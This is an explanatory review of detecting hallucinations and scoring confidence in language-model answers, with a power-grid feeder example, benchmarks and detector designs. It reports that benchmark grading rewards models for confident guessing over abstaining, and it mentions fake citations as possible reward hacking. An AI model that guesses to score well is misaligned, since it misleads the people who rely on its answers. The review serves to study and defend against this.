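# Detecting hallucinations and scoring confidence in language-model answers for safety-critical use

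## What a hallucination is and what can be checked

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it has learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products of this kind. Developers first fit the model to that writing so that it predicts well what comes next, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and drop some of the faults it picked up earlier. Neither stage gives the model a table of facts to look things up in, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. A fluent wrong answer is usually called a hallucination.

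Engineers often try to reduce hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component uses the user's question to fetch passages from a collection of documents, such as a company's operating manuals. The model receives the question and these passages, and writes its answer from the passages. The passages fetched for a question are the evidence. An answer usually contains several claims, which are statements that can be checked one at a time. For example, "The feeder can carry 150 MW and runs to the harbour" contains two claims, and one may be right while the other is wrong.

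### Support and truth

Definitions of hallucination differ in whether they cover only false claims or also unsupported ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the company's own research, uses the word for confident answers that aren't true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) applies it to fluent text that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. A claim is supported if it follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is wrong, and true if it agrees with the world. Many papers call supported claims "faithful" or "grounded" and true claims "factual". In the broad sense, a hallucination is a claim presented as fact that is false or that the given sources do not support, so anyone who reports a hallucination rate should state which of the two they counted.

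The terms for types of hallucination are also ambiguous. Many authors split hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source lacks. Alansari and Luqman point out that extrinsic additions can be accurate. For example, a model may say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and add a correct completion date that the reference text lacks. Other authors use "extrinsic" only for claims that contradict the training data or reality, so by their definition an extrinsic hallucination can't be accurate.

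Suppose a utility runs a RAG assistant over its operating manuals, and a control-room operator asks how much load a particular feeder (a line that carries power out from a substation) can take. The manual gives 150 megawatts (MW), but it dates from before the utility removed another line nearby. The feeder's actual limit, calculated for the current network, is about 78 MW.

Two kinds of check could apply to the assistant's answer. A text-level check uses only words, the language model's outputs or its internal numbers, and the simplest version compares the answer with the manual. A simulator check tests the claim by running a simulation of the physical system, here the power network.

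| Answer | Manual | Supported | True | Comparison with the manual | Simulator check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | old | yes | no | passes | fails |
| 78 MW | old | no | yes | fails | passes |
| 300 MW | old | no | no | fails | fails |
| 78 MW | corrected | yes | yes | passes | passes |

The dangerous answer is 150 MW. Any check against the manual will correctly pass it, because the manual gives that figure. Asking the model the same question ten times would probably not help either, since it could copy 150 from the page each time. Catching the error requires something from outside the manual, such as a simulation of the present network or, with less effort, a clerk who compares the manual's date with the date the line came down. More generally, Alansari and Luqman's review of detection methods finds that retrieval-based checks are extremely sensitive to the quality of the external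 knowledge.

With the old manual still in place, the answer of 78 MW is harder to judge. The comparison flags it, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the utility wanted to know. The flag is useful to an operator who needs every figure to trace back to a document, because the model may have produced 78 by luck, but it is a false alarm for an operator who only wants the true limit. Either check will flag the answer of 300 MW, which is correct for both operators.

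Once somebody corrects the manual, the answer of 78 MW passes every check, including the comparison it failed before, although its wording, the model and the network are all unchanged. Support is a relation between a claim and a particular set of passages, so a claim can gain or lose support when the passages change. The truth of a claim can also change. In this example, 150 MW was the right answer until the line came down.

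### Detectors, confidence scores and guarantees

A detector is a procedure that assigns a hallucination score to a claim or answer. To act on the score, someone must choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A confidence score is a number meant to track the probability that a claim or answer is correct. It is calibrated if about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are correct, and likewise at other values. A score can be calibrated without helping to detect hallucinations. If a model is right 60% of the time, a score of 0.6 on every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the wrong answers.

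A statistical guarantee describes how a procedure performs over many cases. For example, it may state that on average no more than 5% of the answers the procedure lets through will be wrong, provided that future questions resemble the ones used to set it up. It doesn't establish whether any single answer is correct, such as one about a particular feeder on a particular afternoon. A system that can't meet its target may abstain, which means withholding the answer or passing it to a person.

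Four measures describe how well a detector works. Suppose a detector is run on 100 claims, 20 of which are hallucinations. It flags 25 claims, and 15 of those are hallucinations.

- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinations: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good claims that it flags anyway: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
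- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good claim, so a detector that orders 1,360 of the 1,600 possible pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.85, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is coin-tossing.

Precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. If only 20 of 1,000 claims are hallucinations, the same detector flags 15 of them and about 122 of the other 980 claims, so precision drops to about 11%. Operators who see about eight false alarms for every real one tend to stop checking the flagged claims.

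All four numbers also depend on how the test claims were labelled. If the labels record whether each claim is supported, a detector can reach 100% recall and still pass every answer like the 150 MW one, because such answers aren't labelled as errors.

### Why models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, is the most cited recent explanation of hallucinations. It treats them as plausible falsehoods, so it is concerned with whether an answer is true rather than whether it is supported. It offers one argument for each stage of model development.

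The argument about pretraining turns the writing of answers into a sorting problem. Divide all plausible answers into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now build a test called Is-It-Valid (IIV), in which half the examples are valid text from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier must tell them apart. Any language model can act as that classifier: count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. For any model and any error-free training text, the authors prove that

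err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_IIV is its misclassification rate on the test. The term |V|/|E| is small whenever wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ is the gap between the model's probability of producing text above the threshold and the probability of such text in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because as long as a gap remains, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

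The factor of two comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. The classifier can also reject valid text, to which the model gives low probability. A calibrated model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, and there are too few valid answers to account for it, so most of it goes to errors.

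So a model that can't tell valid from invalid answers will write invalid ones, even after training on flawless text. The effect is worst for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next one is new. Models rarely get countries' capitals wrong, because capitals appear constantly in the training text. The rating of one feeder in one utility's manual is probably more like a birthday, since it follows no pattern and would seldom appear in that text.

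A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, argues that hallucination is unavoidable, citing a proof from computability theory that every computable model must hallucinate on some inputs. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because that proof counts any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

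The second argument is that developers don't train the guessing away because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". A model whose best candidate answer has a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by giving it and zero by abstaining, so any guess that might be right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a model that finds nothing useful in its documents still gains by guessing.

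They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. The deduction is three points at a threshold of 0.75 and nine at 0.9.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. When graded on accuracy alone, all four models scored lower with the safeguard (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42). With one point off per error, all four scored higher with it, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When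 the question text included a penalty of three or nine points per error, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always abstains. The experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks worth adopting depends on the grading rule. It did not involve retraining any model under a different rule, so it can't show how many hallucinations better grading would remove.

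Abstaining at the right moments requires a model to separate its true answers from its false ones, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) conjecture in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models lack the means to do this well. In published tests on realistic factual questions, they find AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. GPT-5's fall from 0.49 to 0.42 is a smaller loss of the same kind, about one correct answer in seven.

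The objection doesn't refute the incentive argument, but it does mean that reforming grading could achieve less. Its scope is also limited, since Yona and colleagues mainly discuss models that answer from memory, without documents. It remains unclear how much hallucination is due to inability and how much to incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them empirically, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, still lists the claim that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis that needs randomized tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a suggestive finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that extra training in step-by-step reasoning weakened abstention by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

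### Safety-critical domains

A domain is safety-critical when an error can injure people or damage equipment before anyone notices it. The delay in noticing matters as much as the harm. Someone who asks a model to expand an acronym and gets nonsense will usually find out before it does much harm, but a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, an example from Kalai and colleagues, could injure people first. An operator who trusts the answer of 150 MW loads the feeder to nearly twice its real limit. The equipment starts to heat at once, even though the answer that caused the overload includes a correct reference to the manual.

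If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be correct. Given the AUROC figures above, it would then withhold many correct answers. That is acceptable in a control room if an engineer is available to answer the questions the model declines. Cossio concludes from the inevitability proof that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. This conclusion holds even without the proof, because a model that never invented anything would still have copied 150 MW from the old manual.

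## Classifiers that compare an answer with its source

In the feeder example, the simplest text-level check compared the answer with the manual. A person can do that for one figure but not for thousands of long answers a day, so developers train classifiers to do it. Such a classifier takes the evidence and the answer and scores how well the first supports the second. The score measures only this support, so an answer of 150 MW still passes when checked against the old manual.

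### From an answer to a verdict

The full procedure is to split the answer into claims, pair each claim with passages from the evidence, score each pair, and combine the scores into a verdict on the answer. Some detectors merge two or more of these steps.

The crudest way to split an answer is by sentence. A sentence can contain several claims, so many systems have a language model break it into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. This takes a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small fact-checking models, gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

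Splitting and rewriting sentences before checking them may not improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* reports that GPT-4's average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points when it checked atomic facts instead of whole sentences. For seven smaller checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Rewriting sentences to stand alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the harbour feeder", didn't help either. But these tests supplied the documents in advance. A system that still has to search for evidence may need both steps to find the right passage, and splitting also lets an operator see which part of a sentence failed.

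For pairing, *MiniCheck* uses a scoring model M that takes a document D_j and a claim c and outputs 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. The result for the claim is

max_j M(D_j, c)

so a claim passes if any single document supports it. A claim that needs one sentence from each of two documents will fail unless the system joins them first. The maximum also hides disagreement between documents. If the search returns both the old manual and the corrected one, 150 MW passes, because the old manual supports it.

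The last step matters most when an answer is nearly right. Suppose an answer about the feeder contains ten claims. Nine agree with the manual and score 0.95 each, while the tenth gives the capacity as 300 MW and scores 0.05. The system passes answers that score at least 0.5.

| Rule for combining the ten scores | Score of the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | passes |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | passes |
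| Harmonic mean | 0.34 | fails |
| Minimum | 0.05 | fails |

An answer that gives the wrong capacity still passes if its claim scores are averaged. Adding more good claims makes this worse, because the mean rises to about 0.91 with nineteen good claims and one bad one. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025), a detector for company chatbots, therefore gives the whole answer the score of its worst claim, so one severe error is enough to raise an alarm.

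The drawback of the minimum is false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a fully supported answer fails 40% of the time if it has ten claims and 79% of the time if it has thirty.

In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) tested HHEM, a small classifier from Vectara that gives a whole text one consistency score. HHEM caught 67.2% of hallucinations in short answers but only 32.2% in summaries, where many correct sentences surrounded the error. They then scored the summaries in segments and flagged any summary with a low-scoring segment. Detection rose to 54.4%, but the share of good summaries that passed fell from 79.4% to 69.0%. The new version also searched the source for relevant passages, so segment scoring may not explain the whole gain.

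Cheung (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, compared the rules for combining scores on just over 100 questions about a retailer's staff handbook. Each question had a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. The rules were measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for identifying correct answers. Combining scores by their harmonic mean worked best for separating correct from partly correct answers, with an F1 of 0.81. Taking the minimum score worked worst, with an F1 of 0.66. This was no better than accepting every answer, which would have scored 0.67 because half were correct. The minimum probably did badly because a single score that is too low by chance can cause a correct answer to be rejected. The test was small, and Cheung chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the same answers used for testing. Still, the results suggest that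 the minimum is a good rule only if the checker rarely rejects a supported claim.

### Four designs for scoring

One design uses models built for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how two texts relate. An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning it does neither. For example, the manual's line "The harbour feeder has a capacity of 150 MW" entails "The harbour feeder can carry 150 MW" and contradicts "The harbour feeder has a capacity of 300 MW". It is neutral towards "The harbour feeder entered service in 1987". Detectors often merge contradiction and neutral into "unsupported", although an engineer would want to know whether the manual gives a different figure or none at all.

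Standard NLI training data don't prepare a model well for checking long answers against long documents. *MiniCheck* shows this by comparing two training sets for Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters. The model was tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. It was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. The model scored 61.4% after training on 163,000 ordinary NLI examples, and 74.7% after training on 21,000 difficult NLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones.

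The second design is a small model built specifically for fact-checking and trained on the synthetic examples. To make them, *MiniCheck* used GPT-3.5 to split a claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that established it only when combined. For the claim that the harbour feeder can carry 150 MW, the pair might be "The harbour feeder has the same capacity as the airport feeder" and "The airport feeder can carry 150 MW." GPT-4 then wrote a document that contained all the sentences and so supported the claim. To get a document that didn't support it, *MiniCheck* left out one sentence of a pair, had GPT-4 write the document again, and had it confirm that the fact no longer followed. The two documents are nearly identical, so a model can't learn to separate them by topic or wording and has to check each fact.

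In a second procedure, GPT-4 summarized sections of real documents. The team then removed one sentence at a time from each section and relabelled the facts that the remaining text no longer supported.

The resulting model, MiniCheck-FT5, scored 74.7%, nearly matching GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. Both models are wrong on about a quarter of claims by this measure, and no system in the comparison scored above 60% on ExpertQA, the dataset built from questions that experts wrote. Bespoke Labs' documentation for a successor with 7 billion parameters, *Bespoke MiniCheck*, gives a score of 77.4% on the public leaderboard and a time of about 200 milliseconds per check. These are the developer's own figures, and the leaderboard, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, has added a dataset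 since the original paper, so the 77.4% and 74.7% scores are not exactly comparable.

Token classifiers score each token (a word or part of a word) and so can indicate which words in a sentence are wrong, whereas MiniCheck gives the whole sentence one score. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) joins the evidence, question and answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. Its classifier builds on ModernBERT, a model that processes text in both directions but doesn't generate it. For each token of the answer, the classifier outputs a probability that the token is hallucinated, and the software merges neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span. In the ten-claim answer, it could highlight only "300 MW". The method needs no separate steps for splitting and pairing, and it handles 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) has since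 used the same framework to train classifiers for Danish and Icelandic, with hallucinated training answers written by a language model.

The fourth design uses a language model as a judge. Patronus AI's Lynx is a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained further for this job. According to *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), Lynx receives the question, document and answer in its prompt and checks whether the answer adds information that is not in the document or contradicts it. Lynx writes out its reasoning and then "PASS" or "FAIL". An operator can read the reasoning, but generating it is slower than producing a single number. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which *HalluGuard* (2025) lists among comparable models, makes the reasoning optional.

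Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, reported that their model outperformed GPT-4o on HaluBench, their own test of 15,000 examples. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) lists accuracies of 87.4% for the larger Lynx model, 86.5% for GPT-4o and 80.1% for Llama 3 without the extra training. Patronus AI advertised a bigger lead of 8.3% on medical questions from the PubMedQA dataset. But Lynx was trained on examples from PubMedQA, so *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* left out its results on that dataset. The medical lead is therefore weak evidence of how Lynx would perform in a hospital.

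Judges can also test a claim indirectly. In MetaRAG, a language model rewrites each claim several times, using synonyms in some versions and opposites in others. A second prompt asks whether the evidence supports each version. If the evidence supports the original claim, the synonym versions should get "yes" and the opposite versions "no". A wrong verdict adds 1 point and "not sure" adds 0.5, and the claim's score is the average. A claim about something absent from the evidence should get "not sure" every time, so it scores 0.5, the same as the alarm threshold. Sok and colleagues state the alarm rule once as "exceeds" the threshold and once as at or above it, so whether these claims are flagged depends on which rule is used. Their test set had only 67 answers, all about one company's internal documents.

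| Design | Example | What runs for each answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | RoBERTa-large, 355 million parameters | one pass per pair of texts | probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral |
| Small fact-checker | MiniCheck-FT5, 770 million | one pass per claim and document | a support score for each claim |
| Token classifier | LettuceDetect, 396 million | one pass per answer | a hallucination probability for each token |
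| Judge | Lynx, 8 or 70 billion | one written assessment per answer | reasoning, then PASS or FAIL |

All four need the evidence at run time but don't need access to the model that wrote the answer, so a utility could use any of them with a commercial chatbot.

### RAGTruth and its labels

A trained detector learns to classify answers the way its training labels do. MiniCheck's labels come from how its documents were constructed, while other teams have GPT-4 label real answers. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most widely used human labels.

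Niu and colleagues gathered 2,965 inputs of three kinds: everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, records of restaurants and bars to describe, and news articles to summarize. Six language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, responded to every input, for a total of 17,790 responses. Paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked each hallucinated span and labeled it as one of four types. The examples below adapt their definitions of these types to the feeder.

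- An evident conflict directly contradicts the source, such as 300 MW where the manual gives 150.
- A subtle conflict changes the meaning, such as "must not exceed" where the manual advises operators to avoid a load.
- Evident baseless information is a made-up detail, such as a construction date that the manual lacks.
- Subtle baseless information is an inference or opinion that goes beyond the source, such as a remark that the feeder will cope easily in winter.

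Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review resolved cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, so even people often disagree about where a hallucination begins and ends. The annotators marked 14,289 spans, and 43% of responses had at least one. The rate was 29% for question answering and 69% for business descriptions. GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its responses and the smallest Llama 2 in 62%. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts, which makes MetaRAG's weakness with such additions more serious.

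The labels indicate whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If a model wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards and the record didn't mention payment, the annotators marked a hallucination even though the statement might be true. They tagged such cases separately so that users could treat them differently. Unless users do so, a classifier trained on these labels learns to flag true statements that aren't in the source.

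The usual test set contains 2,700 responses to 450 of the inputs, and *LUMINA* (2025) lists the remaining 15,090 responses as training data. The table shows F1 scores, compiled by Kovács and Recski, for detecting whether a response contains a hallucination.

| Detector | Design | Question answering | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | judge, prompt only | 30.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | judge, prompt only | 45.6 | 63.4 |
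| Luna | small classifier | 51.3 | 65.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | judge trained on RAGTruth | 68.2 | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect, large | token classifier | 70.2 | 79.2 |
| RAG-HAT | judge trained on hallucinations | 74.8 | 83.9 |

The two OpenAI models are historical baselines. GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the hallucinated responses, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged were hallucinated, and a current model with a better prompt might do much better. The table does show that training on the task helps. Llama-2-13B was generally weaker than GPT-4-turbo, but training on RAGTruth put it 15 points ahead. LettuceDetect did slightly better than the trained Llama-2-13B with about a thirtieth of the parameters. RAG-HAT, a Llama 3 judge from 2024, still has the highest score in the comparison.

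The question-answering column is more relevant to a control room. The business descriptions raise the overall scores, partly because hallucinations are so common in them. On questions, LettuceDetect's precision is 66% and its recall 75%, so about a third of its flags are false alarms and it misses a quarter of the bad answers. Finding the exact hallucinated words is harder. LettuceDetect's F1 over all tasks is 58.9 when measured by the characters that the predicted and labelled spans share, compared with 28.3 for GPT-4-turbo.

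Niu and colleagues also tested how much a detector reduces hallucinations in the responses users see. They took two responses to each test input, one from the smallest Llama 2 and one from Mistral-7B, and used their trained Llama-2-13B to choose between them. When they chose at random, 52.4% of the chosen responses contained hallucinations. Choosing the response with fewer spans flagged as hallucinated reduced this to 41.1%. When they accepted only responses with no flagged spans, 19.3% of the accepted responses still contained hallucinations, and 122 of the 450 inputs were left without a response. For a pair of OpenAI models, the stricter rule cut the rate from 9.8% to 4.8% and left only two inputs without a response.

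RAGTruth remains a standard test. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it alongside DelucionQA, a set of questions about car manuals, which are closer to a utility's documents. MiniCheck and Lynx are also still used, and *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) includes both in its experiments. But all the original RAGTruth responses come from 2023 models, so a good score doesn't show that a detector can find the errors of current models. Those errors may be subtler, and Niu and colleagues found that subtle hallucinations were harder to detect.

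### HALT-RAG and calibrated entailment scores

The detectors above mostly give a verdict or an uncalibrated score. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) aim to turn NLI outputs into calibrated probabilities without training a large model. Their system splits the source and the answer into non-overlapping windows of 320 tokens. Two frozen NLI models, whose parameters stay fixed, score each pair of windows. The system keeps the highest and average probability for each relation and adds simple lexical features, such as text lengths and the number of shared words.

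A small classifier, called a meta-classifier because its inputs are other models' outputs, combines these numbers into one score. Goswami and Kurra use logistic regression for summaries and dialogue and a linear support vector classifier for question answering. Both classifiers compute a weighted sum of the inputs but choose the weights differently. A final step converts the score into a probability, using the share of examples with similar scores that were hallucinated.

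To avoid testing the classifier on its own training examples, they split the data into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth. They repeated this until every example had an out-of-fold prediction, meaning one from a classifier that hadn't seen it. They then chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70.

The data came from HaluEval, a benchmark in which half the examples are hallucinated. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of a hallucination and the actual share of hallucinated examples.

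| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.979 | 2% | 0.005 |
| Summaries | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 34% | 0.011 |
| Dialogue | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.739 | 32% | 0.013 |

On summaries and dialogue, the detector flags about a third of the good texts. Its precision on summaries is 0.71 on the benchmark, where half of them are bad, but would drop to about 0.05 if only 2% were bad. Withholding a verdict on the least certain tenth of the summaries raises precision on the benchmark to 0.80.

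The excellent question-answering result is probably due in large part to the benchmark. *HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT to write the hallucinated samples, and such text may have regularities that a classifier can learn without checking any facts. HALT-RAG, which was trained on HaluEval, reached 97.9% accuracy, while HHEM, which Zhang and colleagues used off the shelf, reached only 76.9% on 1,000 questions of the same kind. Goswami and Kurra offer another explanation, compatible with the first, that the question-answer pairs are short and unambiguous.

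The calibration error that Goswami and Kurra report may also be too low, because they appear to have measured it on the same out-of-fold predictions they used to fit the calibration step. The paper names DeBERTa-v3-large as one of the frozen models, but Microsoft publishes it as a general language model without NLI training. Unless Goswami and Kurra used a version with that training, it is unclear how the model could produce meaningful entailment probabilities.

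When parts of the system were removed one at a time, F1 on summaries fell by 4.5 points without the entailment probabilities, 2.1 without the contradiction probabilities, 1.8 with only one NLI model, and 1.3 without the lexical features. Looking for support was thus more useful than looking for contradictions, which fits RAGTruth's finding that most hallucinations are additions.

Goswami and Kurra also note that the windows can separate a statement from the context it depends on, that each task needed its own classifier and threshold, and that they did not measure speed or performance on irrelevant passages. The lack of testing on irrelevant passages is a serious gap for a system named for RAG, because search components often fail to return the clean, relevant sources that HaluEval always supplies.

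### Reading the activations of a second model

A language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, can reveal whether it is drawing on its source. ReDeEP, a detector from 2025, uses them for this purpose, but it needs the activations of the model that wrote the answer, and providers of closed models such as GPT-4 don't expose them. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, instead feed the source, question and finished answer to a separate, small model whose parameters are public, and read that model's activations. The method assumes that an unsupported sentence will leave traces in the activations of any model that processes it alongside the source.

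The most informative traces involve attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens while it processes the current one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. The detector measures how much weight each head puts on the source while the model processes the answer, and how widely that weight spreads. Faithful answers tend to go with broad attention to the source. Singh and colleagues used eighteen signals, and these two made up over 88% of the measured importance in one of their classifiers. The others include word overlap and the output of HHEM, so the system doesn't rely only on activations. A combination of standard classifiers turns all the signals into a hallucination score.

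Singh and colleagues tested seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each ranged from 0.814 to 0.837, against 0.733 for the main version of ReDeEP. Model size made little difference. The smallest model reached 0.825, which makes it practical for a utility to run the detector on its own modest hardware. The best F1 was 0.717, barely above ReDeEP's 0.713.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the RAGTruth table above, because Singh and colleagues split the 15,090 training responses into new training, validation and test sets instead of using the standard test set. The ReDeEP figures, however, come from the earlier paper. Each RAGTruth input has six responses, so if they split the data by response, as they appear to have done, the detector may have trained on answers to the same inputs used in the test. Even so, its F1 is well below LettuceDetect's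 0.792. The paper also reports separate results for GPT-4, Llama 2 and the other models, but according to its limitations section, the data no longer included which model wrote each response. The groups were therefore artificial, and the results can't show that the method works equally well for every generator.

LLM-AggreFact is a fairer test because Singh and colleagues kept it out of training entirely. The seven versions scored 67% to 70% in balanced accuracy on it, 5 to 8 points below MiniCheck-FT5. MiniCheck-FT5 doesn't need the generator's activations either, so for closed generators the new method has an advantage over ReDeEP but not yet over ordinary fact-checkers. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to cutting every source to 1,200 characters in training, when LLM-AggreFact's sources average about 3,000. They expect retraining on longer sources and more data to narrow the gap to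 between one and three points, but have not yet reported testing this.

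## Signals from the model's own uncertainty

The classifiers described so far compare the answer with a source, so they can't be used when an operator asks a chatbot about the harbour feeder without attaching a manual. Other detectors look for signs that the model was uncertain when it wrote the answer. For example, if the model answers 150 MW, then 120, then 200 when the operator repeats the question, the operator has reason to distrust all three answers.

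In this section, a hallucination means a false claim, because there is no source to check the answer against. The choice of detector depends on what the model's provider exposes. Detectors that repeat a question need only ordinary access. Those that use token probabilities need an interface that returns them, and many don't (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*). Detectors that read the model's activations usually require running an open model.

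### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain why this might track truth with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many occupations, and the one it picks is likely to be wrong. They score a sentence of J tokens, with probabilities p_1 to p_J, in two ways:

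average = −(1/J) · Σ_j log p_j

maximum = max_j (−log p_j)

A higher score means more uncertainty. The maximum depends only on the least likely token, so a long run of predictable words doesn't lower the score when one number is doubtful.

These scores mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always gives 150 MW may still divide its probability among "The limit is 150 MW", "It can carry 150 MW" and dozens of other sentences, so each one looks unlikely.

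### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply may be a phrase, a percentage or a choice from a list. In one scheme that Bouchard and Chauhan describe, the model rates its answer as incorrect, uncertain or correct, and these ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1. In a more elaborate method, P(True), the user shows the model several answers it has sampled, then its main answer, and asks whether the main answer is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the reply "True".

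When a model is asked whether its own answer is true, its reply is more text from the same model, and the usefulness of that reply varies greatly between models. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) tested this method, known as P(True), on four sets of questions. Its AUROC was 0.44 to 0.47 with Llama 2, slightly worse than chance, and 0.65 to 0.84 with a newer and larger Mistral model.

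How a question is put to the model also affects how well its stated confidence is calibrated. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that calibration is better if the model first lists several possible answers. Longer reasoning may make calibration worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones.

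### Agreement between sampled answers

Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT, a detector that has the model generate new answers to the same question and checks whether they support the original. It needs neither token probabilities nor the model's assessment of its own answer. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely token.

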